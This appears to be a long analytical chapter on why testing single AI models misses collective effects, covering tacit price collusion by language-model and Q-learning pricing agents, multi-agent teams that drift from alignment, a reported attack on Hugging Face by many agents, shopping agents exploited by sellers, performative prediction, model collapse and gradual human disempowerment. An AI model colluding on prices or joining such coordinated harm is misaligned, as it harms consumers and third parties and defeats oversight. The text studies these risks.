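An AI system is aligned if it acts in accordance with human intentions or values. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that alignment does not compose, meaning that a group of aligned agents is not always aligned itself, and that developers therefore have to establish alignment again at each level, from the model to the team to the society around it. In July 2026, outside any experiment on group behaviour, many of OpenAI's agents joined in an unintended attack on the AI company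 Hugging Face. Anderson cites the attack as a sign that safety often fails to compose, but notes that it was unclear how much alignment training those models had received.

Großmann also concedes that none of the experiments establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. In the results from Shen and colleagues, for example, single agents running Opus 4.1 averaged 5.75 out of 7 for ethics when they complied with a request, and the single agent's news program far exceeded its misinformation limit. The study defines misalignment as departure from what the single agent does, so the single agent is aligned by definition.

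How much this matters depends on what full alignment requires. If it requires agents to ask what their piece of work is for and not to drop colleagues who object, then the agents in the loan consultancy were individually flawed, and testing them alone on the full request failed to expose the flaw. The improvement with Opus 4.5 fits this reading if better training of the individual model closed the gap. If alignment means only passing the tests that developers now run on single agents, then individually aligned agents can form a misaligned team, as Opus 4.1 shows. That weaker claim is enough to rule out certifying a team from its members' scores.

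It is an open question whether perfectly aligned agents that all serve the same client could still form a harmful team. Agents that serve different people can cause harm even if none of them is flawed. Two agents may each faithfully carry out their own employer's wishes and still leave both employers worse off, like the two firms that adopted the same hiring algorithm.

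## Strategic responses in markets

When sellers let AI agents set their prices, their results depend on which tools their rivals have adopted. The same is true of firms that share a hiring algorithm and job applicants who have a chatbot write their letters. A tester can measure how such a tool affects one user while everyone else behaves as before, but that measurement no longer applies once others adopt the tool or adjust to those who have.

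### Two firms and two prices

Suppose two firms sell similar products that each cost 1 to make, and each firm can charge a low price of 1.47 or a high price of 1.92. The table shows their profits per period, calculated from the demand formula in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024).

| | Firm B charges 1.47 | Firm B charges 1.92 |
| --- | --- | --- |
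| Firm A charges 1.47 | A earns 22, B earns 22 | A earns 37, B earns 12 |
| Firm A charges 1.92 | A earns 12, B earns 37 | A earns 34, B earns 34 |

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party can gain by changing only its own. If the firms set prices once, the only equilibrium in the table is for both to charge 1.47. When both charge 1.92, either firm can raise its profit from 34 to 37 by cutting its price.

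Firms that meet every day have more options. Suppose each charges 1.92 until the other cuts its price, and 1.47 ever after. The most profitable cut, to about 1.66, earns 41.0 for one period instead of 33.8, but only 22.3 in each period after that. If a firm values next period's profit at $\delta$ times today's, the cut does not pay as long as

$$\frac{33.8}{1-\delta}\ge 41.0+\frac{22.3\,\delta}{1-\delta},\qquad\text{or}\qquad \delta\ge\frac{41.0-33.8}{41.0-22.3}\approx0.39$$

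A firm that changes its prices daily values tomorrow's profit almost as much as today's, so these strategies are an equilibrium too. Economists call this tacit collusion, because the prospect of retaliation keeps the price high without any agreement between the firms.

Suppose a tester runs two pricing agents against a rival that always charges 1.47. One agent also always charges 1.47. The other starts at 1.92 and then copies the rival's price from the previous period. Their test results are identical from the second period on. But in a market, two copies of the first agent keep charging 1.47 and two copies of the second keep charging 1.92, so customers of the second pair pay 31% more. Testing against a rival fixed at 1.92 would distinguish the agents, but the first would score higher (37 against 34), even though two copies of the second earn more than two copies of the first.

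### Programs that learn to keep prices high

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether programs would find such strategies by trial and error. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of estimates and corrects it as it goes. Each entry $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total future profit from charging price $a$ in situation $s$, where the situation is the pair of prices from the previous period. With 15 possible prices, the table has $15\times15\times15=3{,}375$ entries. After each period, the program updates one of them:

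$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[\pi+\delta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit the program has just earned, $s'$ is the new situation, and $\alpha$ sets how fast new experience replaces old. The program picks prices at random at first, and later mostly picks the one with the highest estimate. It is given no information about the market in advance, and the two programs exchange only their prices.

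Calvano and colleagues measured the result as a profit gain,

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N}$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per firm, $\pi^N$ is the profit in the one-period equilibrium and $\pi^M$ is the profit if a single monopolist set both prices. So $\Delta$ is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. In their main experiment, which they ran 1,000 times, it averaged 85%. Across 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation, it stayed between 70% and 90%.

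To check whether the high prices only reflected poor learning, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. When both programs had been charging 1.78, the other responded by cutting its own price to about 1.54. Both then gradually returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven periods. The program forced to cut its price ended up worse off in more than 95% of cases. When the researchers had the programs give much less weight to future profits ($\delta=0.35$), so that retaliation hardly mattered, the profit gain fell to 16%.

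They also split up pairs that had settled on high prices and matched each program with one it had not faced before. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way as the new pairs adapted. The swap itself did not change any program's table of estimates, so examining one program could not have revealed the market price, because the high price depended on how two particular programs had come to respond to each other.

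### Language models that set prices

Fish and colleagues ran a similar market with language models. In each of 300 periods, each agent received its own cost, sales and profits, both firms' recent prices, and notes it had written for itself. It was not told the demand formula or that its rival was an AI. Both versions of the prompt made long-run profit the top priority. One version added that the agent should not take actions that undermine profitability, and the other added that undercutting a competitor usually leads to more sales.

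Pairs of GPT-4 agents settled above the competitive price of 1.47 with both the profitability prompt and the undercutting prompt. The profitability prompt led to the higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was 1.69 and the profit gain was about 55%. The undercutting prompt gave the agents no new information, because agents with the profitability prompt also answered, when asked, that a lower price would sell more.

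The agents' notes help explain the difference. Agents with the profitability prompt wrote more about avoiding price wars. To test whether these remarks affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it set prices again. The agent chose substantially higher prices, while sentences about undercutting led to lower ones.

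GPT-4 did well on two checks that a careful buyer might make. As the only seller in a market, it found nearly the most profitable price within 100 periods in all three runs. None of the other models did. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether it would lead a user to collude with other sellers, the answer was no. A merchant who relied on both results could still end up charging close to a monopoly price in a market with other sellers.

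Newer models do the same, to varying degrees. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the profitability prompt. The average price was 1.79 and the profit gain about 43%, lower than GPT-4's but well above the competitive level. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that patient agents, which give weight to future profit, raised prices 22% above the competitive benchmark with DeepSeek-R1 and 57% above it with a recent closed model. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made little difference.

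Prompts can also lower prices, though it is hard to predict which ones will. In the same 2026 study, telling patient agents to avoid collusion, without saying how, lowered prices to 29% below the competitive benchmark. Fish and colleagues tried a prompt saying that early profit is better than late profit, which in theory should weaken collusion, but GPT-4's average price barely changed and its notes mentioned price wars more often.

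### German petrol stations

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to German petrol stations' profit margins after pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred adoption by testing each station's pricing for structural breaks, which are abrupt and lasting changes. Most breaks came around the time the software spread.

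Stations that adopt the software may differ from those that don't. For example, a station owner might buy it because they expect tougher competition, and the comparison would then mix the effect of the software with the effect of competition. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption decisions at brand headquarters to predict which stations would adopt, reasoning that headquarters does not base its decisions on conditions at a single station.

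In a 2020 working paper, Assad and her co-authors found that adopting pricing software raised petrol stations' margins by an average of 9%, but only for stations with competitors nearby. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change when one adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did. A trial that gave the software to one station in each of 100 such places would probably have found no effect on margins, and so would have missed the increase that occurred when both stations used it.

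The lack of any increase at stations without competitors is also useful evidence, because software that only found better prices should have helped them too, but it does not prove that the programs learned to retaliate. Software from one developer, a2i Systems, was widely adopted in Germany (Harrington, 2024). Some neighbouring stations may therefore have followed the same pricing rule, which could raise margins without either program adapting to the other. A structural break can also have other causes, so some stations may be in the wrong group.

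### Can competition or regulation bring prices down?

One reason to doubt the simulations is that Q-learning is slow. At a typical setting, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years if a period lasts five minutes, though they began to raise profits much earlier. The objection applies much less to language models, which reach high prices within 300 periods and need no training in the market.

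The number of sellers is a better reason for doubt. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, the profit gain fell from 85% with two firms to 64% with three and 56% with four. Where an outside firm came and went at random, it fell below 60%, and undercutting often paid. Fish and colleagues' main results are for two sellers, so they say little about an online marketplace with 50. (People find it harder still. In early laboratory experiments, groups of four or more sellers almost never colluded, although some later experiments found that they could.)

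Firms may also have reason to change their agents. In an experiment by Fish and colleagues, an agent with the undercutting prompt earned more than a competing agent with the profitability prompt. A firm that noticed this might rewrite its prompt, and its rival might then follow. Prices therefore also depend on which prompts firms would settle on in equilibrium.

Regulators could change the rules of the market instead. A firm can retaliate against a rival only if it sees the rival's price, and Calvano and colleagues found only modest profit gains when their programs had no memory of past prices. But prices are hard to hide from rivals when customers need to see them. *Institutional AI* (2026) proposes governing groups of language-model sellers through public rules.

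Calvano and colleagues also suggest that competition authorities could obtain a firm's pricing program and test it in a copy of its market, which is impossible with a human manager. An authority would need the programs of both competing firms, in the state they had reached by dealing with each other. In the experiment with re-matched pairs, testing a suspect program against an unfamiliar rival would have shown a profit gain of about 20%, instead of the 85% reached by the original pairs.

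### When everyone can write a good application

AI can also change a market by making information less useful. Suppose a letter tailored to a particular job takes a strong programmer two minutes to write and a weak one ten, and any applicant would spend up to five minutes to improve their chance of being hired. Only strong programmers will write tailored letters, so employers can use the letters to identify them. The economist Michael Spence called this signalling, and it works because the signal is harder for weak candidates to send. If a chatbot writes the letter in seconds, everyone sends one, and employers learn nothing from it.

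Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where programmers bid for short jobs and attach a written proposal. Their study, *Making Talk Cheap*, covers about 61,000 job posts and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They used a language model to score how well each proposal fitted its job post, on nine criteria such as whether the writer had understood the task. They lowered the score if the worker had sent nearly the same text elsewhere. They measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the post and the application.

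Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Workers who put in more effort wrote higher-scoring proposals and were more likely to complete the job. After language models came into wide use, employers gave much less weight to the scores, and the scores no longer predicted whether a hired worker would finish the job. Among proposals that workers wrote with the platform's own AI tool, those that took more effort tended to score lower.

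A trial that gave the tool to a single applicant in 2021 might well have measured a real advantage for that applicant, but the advantage existed only because employers still believed that a tailored proposal took work.

To estimate what the loss of the signal does to hiring, Galdin and Silbert built a model of how workers choose their bids and effort and how employers choose among them. They fitted it to data from before ChatGPT, then removed the written proposals and computed the new equilibrium. Compared with the original market:

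- employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often;
- average wages on the platform fell by 5%, and the share of posts that led to a hire by 1.5%;
- workers' total benefit fell by 4%, while employers' rose by less than 1%.

Ability matters less in this market partly because the strongest workers tend to charge more, and without proposals to set them apart, they lose to cheaper rivals. A worker's rating and other visible details are little help, since they account for only about 3% of the variation in ability.

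These percentages describe a simulated market in which proposals carry no information and nothing replaces them. Real employers can set a short test or hold an interview, so the actual loss may well be smaller. The raw data don't show whether it is. Applications per job rose from 29 to 63, but employers filled jobs at 97% of the earlier rate, and workers completed them at 99% of the earlier rate. The lowest bidder won 16% of awarded jobs, down from 24%, although the model predicts stronger price competition. This could mean that employers had found another way to judge workers, or simply that each bidder faced about twice as many rivals.

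### Agents that buy and agents that sell

When AI agents act for both buyers and sellers, sellers can exploit weaknesses in the buyers' agents. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), most of them at Microsoft, simulated such a market in *Magentic Marketplace*. In one version, agents for 100 customers looked for Mexican meals among agents for 300 restaurants. The customers' agents could search, exchange messages, receive offers and pay. A customer benefited only if the order included every dish requested and the restaurant had every feature requested, such as outdoor seating. The researchers added up the customers' benefits and subtracted the prices they paid.

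When the search tool gave each agent the three best-matching restaurants, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total. They did less well with an ordinary keyword search. Increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced the total by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (with minimal reasoning) and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few restaurants however many they saw. A test of how well an agent chooses among three good options would have shown almost none of this.

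All the models also tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a restaurant as a better offer. Real restaurant owners would notice that they gained more from answering quickly than from improving the food or cutting prices. Once they all answered instantly, none would have an advantage, and customers would get no better food. *Institutional AI* describes a 2026 study by Affonso in which platforms and sellers separately learned complementary strategies that exploited the biases of shopping agents and harmed consumers, without any agreement.

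Bansal and colleagues suspect that the harm from longer lists comes from the design of their market as well as from the models. If so, a platform could reduce the harm without waiting for better agents, for instance by holding all offers for a minute and then delivering them together in random order, so that no restaurant gained by sending its offer first.

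## How deployment changes the data, ideas and people a model was tested on

When restaurants learn to answer shopping agents faster, they change the market in which those agents work. A model can also change its surroundings without anyone trying to exploit it. A bank's forecasts affect which borrowers repay, and people ask fewer programming questions in public when a chatbot can answer them. The model was therefore tested under conditions that its use has since changed.

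### Predictions that change their own target

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank judges a borrower risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

Let $q$ stand for a model and $D(q)$ for the distribution of cases and outcomes that arises once people act on that model's predictions. An ordinary test treats the distribution as fixed. Here a new model brings new data with it. Companies usually deal with an outdated model by retraining it on recent data, which gives the loop

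$$q_{t+1}=\arg\min_{q}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(q_t)}\,[\ell(z;q)]$$

where $\ell(z;q)$ is the error of model $q$ on case $z$. Each new model is the one with the lowest average error on the data that the previous model produced. A model is a stable point if retraining on its own data returns the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that the retraining loop converges to a single stable point if $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit, where movement is the smallest average distance the data points would have to shift to turn one distribution into the other. $\gamma$ is how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from its best setting, and $\beta$ is how much the slope of the error changes when the data change. If $\varepsilon$ is larger than $\gamma/\beta$, retraining may never converge.

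Two invented feedback loops show the difference. In the first, 5% of a bank's borrowers default at the lowest interest rate, and each percentage point of forecast default raises interest enough to make another 0.5% of borrowers default. If the forecast default rate is $q$, the actual rate is $5\%+0.5q$. In the second, a traffic app forecasts a delay of $q$ minutes on a bridge, and drivers who see a long delay take another route. The actual delay is $40-1.2q$ minutes, or zero if that is negative. Both models minimise squared error, so each retrained forecast equals the latest average outcome.

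| Round of retraining | Forecast default rate | Forecast delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 5% | 20 minutes |
| 1 | 7.5% | 16 minutes |
| 2 | 8.75% | 20.8 minutes |
| 3 | 9.4% | 15.0 minutes |
| 4 | 9.7% | 22.0 minutes |
| Much later | 10% | 0 and 40 minutes in turn |

With squared error, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ both equal 2, so the condition is $\varepsilon<1$. The loan loop has $\varepsilon=0.5$, so its distance from the stable point halves every round. The bridge loop has $\varepsilon=1.2$, so its swings grow. A forecast of 18.2 minutes would come true, but retraining moves the forecast away from that value. If the app moved its forecast only halfway towards the latest delay, the forecast would go from 20 to 18 to 18.2 minutes and stay there. The failure therefore depends on how the company retrains as well as on how drivers respond.

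Sometimes no forecast can come true once it is published. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and 0 whenever it is above, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. No forecast comes true here because the outcome jumps suddenly at one half. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, describe a 1954 result showing that if the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast comes true after it is published.

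A stable model isn't necessarily a good one. The bank's 10% forecast is correct, and every test on current data confirms it, but twice as many borrowers default as would at the lowest interest rate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. A model that always forecast 0% would lead to low interest rates, which would prevent half the defaults. Its average squared error would be 0.05, compared with 0.09 for the stable model. A company can therefore reduce its model's error either by learning how people behave or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

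*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however predictions influence the data, though the accurate predictions are often undesirable. This result counts against the strongest version of the claim that collective outcomes are unpredictable. But somebody still has to find out how people respond, and a bank with only records from before it used the model can't tell whether $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 or 1.2.

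Perdomo and colleagues ran a simulation with real credit records but had to assume how applicants would respond. They supposed that applicants would adjust details such as their number of open credit lines to look safer. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants adjusted little and diverged when they adjusted a lot. Real lenders also have less complete data, since they learn only whether the applicants they accepted repay. Retraining on those cases alone can undermine convergence, according to *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026). Studying existing customers can also mislead. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) describes a worst case in which predictions come true for an app's current users but fail in the wider population.

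### Individual gains and a shared stock of ideas

Deployment can also use up something people share. A fishing boat with a better net catches more, but if every boat has one, the stock of fish may shrink. Similarly, a model may help each person write, but if many people use it, the variety of ideas in circulation may shrink.

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly assigned the writers to work alone, with the option of one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, or with the option of up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing at first who had been offered help.

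| Compared with writers working alone | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty, as rated | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness, as rated | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories, in points out of 100 | +0.87 | +0.72 |

The usefulness score included whether a publisher might develop the story into a book. Writers who scored lowest for creativity on a word-association test gained the most, and those who scored highest gained almost nothing.

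To measure similarity, Doshi and Hauser converted each story into a list of numbers that represents its content and compared it with the average of the other stories in its group. The increases were less than one point, but they equal 10.7% and 8.9% of the range of scores among people writing alone, which was only 8.1 points. Stories by writers with access to AI ideas were also about 5% closer to those ideas, which suggests that the writers stayed close to the ideas they started with.

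Access to the ideas was assigned at random, so this is good evidence that it caused the similarity. It is weaker evidence about literature, because the stories were very short, all the ideas came from one model, and the writers didn't read one another's work, so effects couldn't build up over time. A tool that deliberately offered each writer a different idea might reduce variety less. Detecting the similarity required comparing the stories with one another rather than rating each one separately, but it didn't require new writers.

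How much the loss matters depends on what people do with the stories. Someone who reads one story benefits from a higher average, but a publisher who picks the best of 100 also depends on the spread of quality. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 100 lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. A tool that raised the average by 0.3 standard deviations but narrowed the spread by more than 12% would therefore make the publisher's best story worse. Doshi and Hauser measured how similar the stories' content was, not how much their quality varied, so their experiment does not show whether such a publisher would gain or lose.

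A similar pattern may exist in science. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu et al., 2024) examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers trained a language model to identify from titles and abstracts which papers had used AI, and it agreed well with expert judges. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

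Hao and colleagues then mapped the papers so that those on related topics lay close together, and compared the areas covered by samples of AI and non-AI papers. The AI samples covered 4.63% less. Papers citing the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another than papers citing the same non-AI paper, so researchers following up the same AI result engaged less with each other's work. The best explanation the researchers found was that AI is most useful where data are plentiful, and scientists who adopt it gather there.

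The study is less conclusive about science as a whole than its title suggests. It compares AI papers with other papers, and AI papers could cover a narrower range of topics yet still widen the overall range if they would otherwise not have been written. They made up only 0.75% of the collection, so their effect on the overall range was probably slight. Scientists who adopt AI may have been more productive anyway. Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers and found that AI adopters still had an advantage, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause. Most of the papers predate language models, and the evidence from 2023 onwards is preliminary.

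### Fewer questions in public

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Anyone can read the answers, and AI developers have used them as training data. A programmer who asks a chatbot instead gets help faster but leaves no public answer for the next person with the same problem.

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) estimates how much ChatGPT reduced posting on Stack Overflow in its first six months. Weekly posts fell from about 60,000 to 40,000, but they had already been falling by about 7,000 a year since 2016. The researchers therefore compared Stack Overflow with four sites that they expected ChatGPT to affect less. Two were its Russian version and a Chinese equivalent, whose users had no official access to ChatGPT. The other two covered university and research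 mathematics, which ChatGPT then handled poorly.

The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change on the comparison sites from the change on Stack Overflow. It works if all the sites would have followed similar trends without ChatGPT, as they roughly had before. By this measure, posting was 25% lower after six months and 15% lower on average over the period. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues regard the 25% as a lower bound, because some people on the comparison sites used ChatGPT too. It is a lower bound only if nothing else drove people away from Stack Overflow, but not the comparison sites, at the same time.

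Posting fell among new and expert users alike, and the votes that posts received hardly changed, so the site lost useful posts as well as repetitive questions from beginners. The fall was larger for widely used programming languages, about which ChatGPT had more training data.

The decline has since become almost total. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) reports 109,120 new questions in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, 17,915 in December 2024 and 969 in September 2026. These figures exclude questions the site has deleted, so they vary somewhat with the date of the query.

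We should not attribute all of that fall to AI. The monthly number of questions had already nearly halved between its peak in March 2014 and the release of ChatGPT, and Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* reports that many users blame hostile moderators. The comparison sites are also less useful for isolating AI's effect now that AI models are good at mathematics. Stack Overflow disputes that the number of questions is the right measure. In a reply that Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) reproduces, the company says that 64% of developers in its survey visit less often for simple questions, but that developers also report asking harder ones and visiting to check AI answers. However, the site receives fewer than 1,000 questions a month, so it cannot be receiving many hard ones.

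The harm may also be smaller than it appears from the numbers, because a chatbot can answer most old questions and few people need a new public answer to them. The loss is more serious for software that appeared after a model's training, since fewer people now write about its faults in public. KIberblick considers it an open question whether models can make up for this from documentation and code. AI developers can also learn from their users' conversations, but those belong to the company that runs the chatbot, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out, so rival companies lose access to knowledge they could once use.

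### Training on generated text

As people post less and AI models write more, a growing share of the text available for training comes from earlier models. When developers train each new model on the output of the last, the models can deteriorate, which is called model collapse. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) cites Shumailov and colleagues (2024), among others, for the finding that models trained this way can lose parts of the original data distribution. It cites Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) for the reply that keeping real data can stabilise this process.

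A simple calculation shows how both can be right. Suppose a model learns from $n$ texts, reproduces their mix of topics exactly, and writes $n$ new texts. If the next model trains only on the new texts, some topics will by chance appear less often than before, and a topic that appears in none of them can never return. Let $V_t$ be the probability that two randomly chosen texts in the training data concern different topics, after $t$ rounds. Its expected value is

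$$V_t=V_0\left(1-\frac1n\right)^t$$

With $n=100$, only 37% of the variety remains after 100 rounds.

If each model instead trains on all the earlier texts, including the human originals, the new batch in round $t$ makes up just $1/(t+1)$ of the collection, and its chance fluctuations matter less and less. The expected variety becomes

$$V_t=V_0\prod_{j=2}^{t+1}\left(1-\frac{1}{nj^2}\right)$$

which is still 99.4% of the original after 100 rounds, and hardly falls any further however long the process continues.

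Real models don't reproduce their data exactly. Suppose each model writes about a rare topic 10% less often than it appears in the training data. If developers train each new model only on the previous one's output, the topic's share falls to 0.003% of its original value after 100 rounds. If they keep all the earlier data, the share falls to 66% and continues to decline slowly as generated text outweighs the original text. If half of every training set is human text with the original mix of topics, the share levels off at 91%. Keeping old data can prevent losses due to chance, but to counter a systematic bias, developers must also limit the proportion of generated text.

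These are toy models, and developers also filter and select their training data. But the calculation shows why new human writing matters even to a developer with a complete archive of past writing. The archive covers only what people knew when they wrote it, so it contains nothing about a programming library released last month.

A test of one model at one time cannot predict this kind of loss. In the example with the 10% bias, a topic that appears in 1% of human text appears in 0.9% of the first model's text, and a tester would need tens of thousands of outputs to detect that difference reliably. The decline becomes obvious only over several rounds, and its speed depends on what developers put in the training data.

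### How users change with long use

People also adapt to a tool. They learn what it is good at, change how often they check its answers, and stop practising what it does for them. *Performative Prediction* treats deployment as a change in data, but deployment may also change users' skills.

Most experiments with AI tools, including the one by Doshi and Hauser, last a single session. Suppose workers solve 70% of problems alone and 85% with a model, so a one-session study measures a gain of 15 percentage points. After a year of always using the model, they might solve only 55% alone and still 85% with it. A second one-session study would measure a gain of 30 points, twice the first, even though workers solve no more problems with the model than before.

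A tool that explains its answers might instead teach its users, who could then solve 80% alone after a year. The second study would then report a gain of only five points and make the tool look worse. In both cases, the benefit measured in a session depends on what users can do without help, which earlier use has already changed.

These studies don't settle whether skills decline. *Human vs. LLM Creativity* warns that heavy reliance on AI could erode human creative skill. The Stack Overflow survey shows that habits have changed, but a programmer who visits the site less may be as capable as before. Using Stack Overflow's 2023 developer survey, Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also found that ChatGPT users were less likely to post on or regularly visit the site than otherwise similar programmers. Because the survey describes programmers at a single point in time, it cannot show whether ChatGPT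 had changed these users or had attracted those who already posted less.

To measure how an AI tool changes people's skills, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to use it for months and others to go without it, then test both groups without the tool. Testing only the users, before and after, would not be enough, because people also improve with experience and the problems they face change. Researchers would also need to follow up with people who dropped out, since those whose skills suffered might be the most likely to give up on an unaided test. They would have to record how much the comparison group used AI outside the study, because preventing people from using it at home is hard.

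Even a well-run trial would miss some of the effect. If everyone in an office stops practising a skill, nobody is left to correct the model or teach beginners, and a trial that gives the tool to one worker in ten would not detect this. Employers may also hire fewer beginners, and a study of how team members' skills change cannot include people who never joined the team. In the papers that Hao and colleagues studied, teams using AI had an average of 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 in other teams, though this doesn't show that AI displaced anybody.

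## Institutions that come to depend less on people

An employer that hires fewer beginners has less reason to train them or keep them content. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole societies, arguing that governments, markets and cultures have served people partly because they needed human work, taxes, attention and consent. If AI can replace these contributions, people may lose influence even if every AI system does what its user asks. The paper uses the term "gradual disempowerment" for such a loss when it becomes effectively irreversible without any AI system seizing power.

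### The argument in six claims

1. Large institutions broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People influence institutions deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also influence them simply because institutions need their work and thought.
3. If institutions need less human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
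4. Some institutions already reward harmful behaviour, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Power in one institution helps to gain power in others, as when a rich industry lobbies a government, so a loss of human influence can spread.
6. If several institutions drift away from what people want at once, people may no longer be able to command resources or affect outcomes.

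The argument depends mostly on the second half of claim 2. Consumers can buy coffee because they have money, which most of them earn by working. Governments need taxpayers and an educated workforce. Even dictators need people to staff their security services, and those people may refuse an order.

Competition gives institutions a motive to replace people. A firm whose managers check every decision may lose to a rival that lets AI decide faster, and a government may fear losing to a rival state in the same way. Employers will also have more reason to use AI if people stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, because there will be fewer skilled applicants.

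Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to afford food, land or energy. The researchers support their argument with historical examples, but nobody has observed the whole sequence they describe.

### One state through the steps

Imagine a government that raises 70% of its revenue from wages and workers' spending, and 30% from company profits.

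| What happens | What a single-model evaluation could observe |
| --- | --- |
| A model learns to do accounts, insurance claims and software as well as staff do | Its success on those tasks |
| Firms replace staff because their rivals have, and the share of revenue from workers falls to 30% | Nothing beyond the model's abilities and running cost |
| The government uses models in its tax office and police | Whether the model follows lawful orders and refuses unlawful ones |
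| A strike now costs the government less, so it concedes less | Nothing |
| Ministers choose among options that a model has drafted | Which options the model leaves out in test cases, but not whether ministers look elsewhere |
| A new government wants officials to take decisions again, but few people still have the skills | Nothing |

Suppose workers threaten a strike that would halve the government's revenue from their work for a year, and the reform they want would cost 20% of a year's total revenue. When 70% of revenue comes from workers, the strike would cost the government 35%, so it gives way. When only 30% does, the strike would cost 15%, so it refuses. It starts refusing once the workers' share drops below 40%. A firm that automates 100 jobs hardly changes that share, and its managers have no reason to take the effect into account. Workers can therefore lose their leverage even if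 every model in the country obeys its user perfectly.

Replacing officials with obedient AI can also remove a check on power. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to want AI partly because, unlike human officials, a well-controlled system does not defy authority out of personal conviction. A model that refused unlawful orders would restore some of that check, and testers can measure such refusals. But the refusals would not help if the government first changed the law to make its orders lawful, and they would not restore the workers' leverage.

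### Measures of human influence

Labour's share of income, which moves with employment and wages, would show whether people are losing their main source of income. The figure depends on how statisticians calculate it. Kulveit and colleagues cite a series in which the US share stayed around 60% for over a century, while official figures reported by the journalist Meyerson fell from 70% in 1947 to 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025. Calculating the share is difficult partly because it is unclear whether some national income counts as labour's, according to econjared in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*

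Workers' total pay can rise even as labour's share of output falls. If output rises from 100 to 150 while labour's share falls from 60% to 50%, total pay rises from 60 to 75. Autor and Kausik (2026) prove in *Resolving the automation paradox* that in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, automation raises wages as long as labour's share is above a certain level. But rising wages would not refute Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because in their illustration wages grow at first and then collapse before AI can do every task.

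The share of public revenue that depends on wages would show more directly how much revenue a government would lose if people stopped working. This measure can mislead if a government taxes AI companies, pays the proceeds to citizens and then taxes their spending. The sales tax looks like revenue from people, although the government is only recovering its own payments. The measure also leaves out the state's need for soldiers and officials.

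RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI system handles. A fall in overrides from 5% to 1% could mean that the system had improved or that people had stopped checking it. An organisation could tell which by inserting recommendations it knows to be wrong and counting how many its staff catch. Counting the decisions that people have a formal right to reverse would be easier, but it would not show whether they still know how to reverse them. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) therefore recommends that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making.

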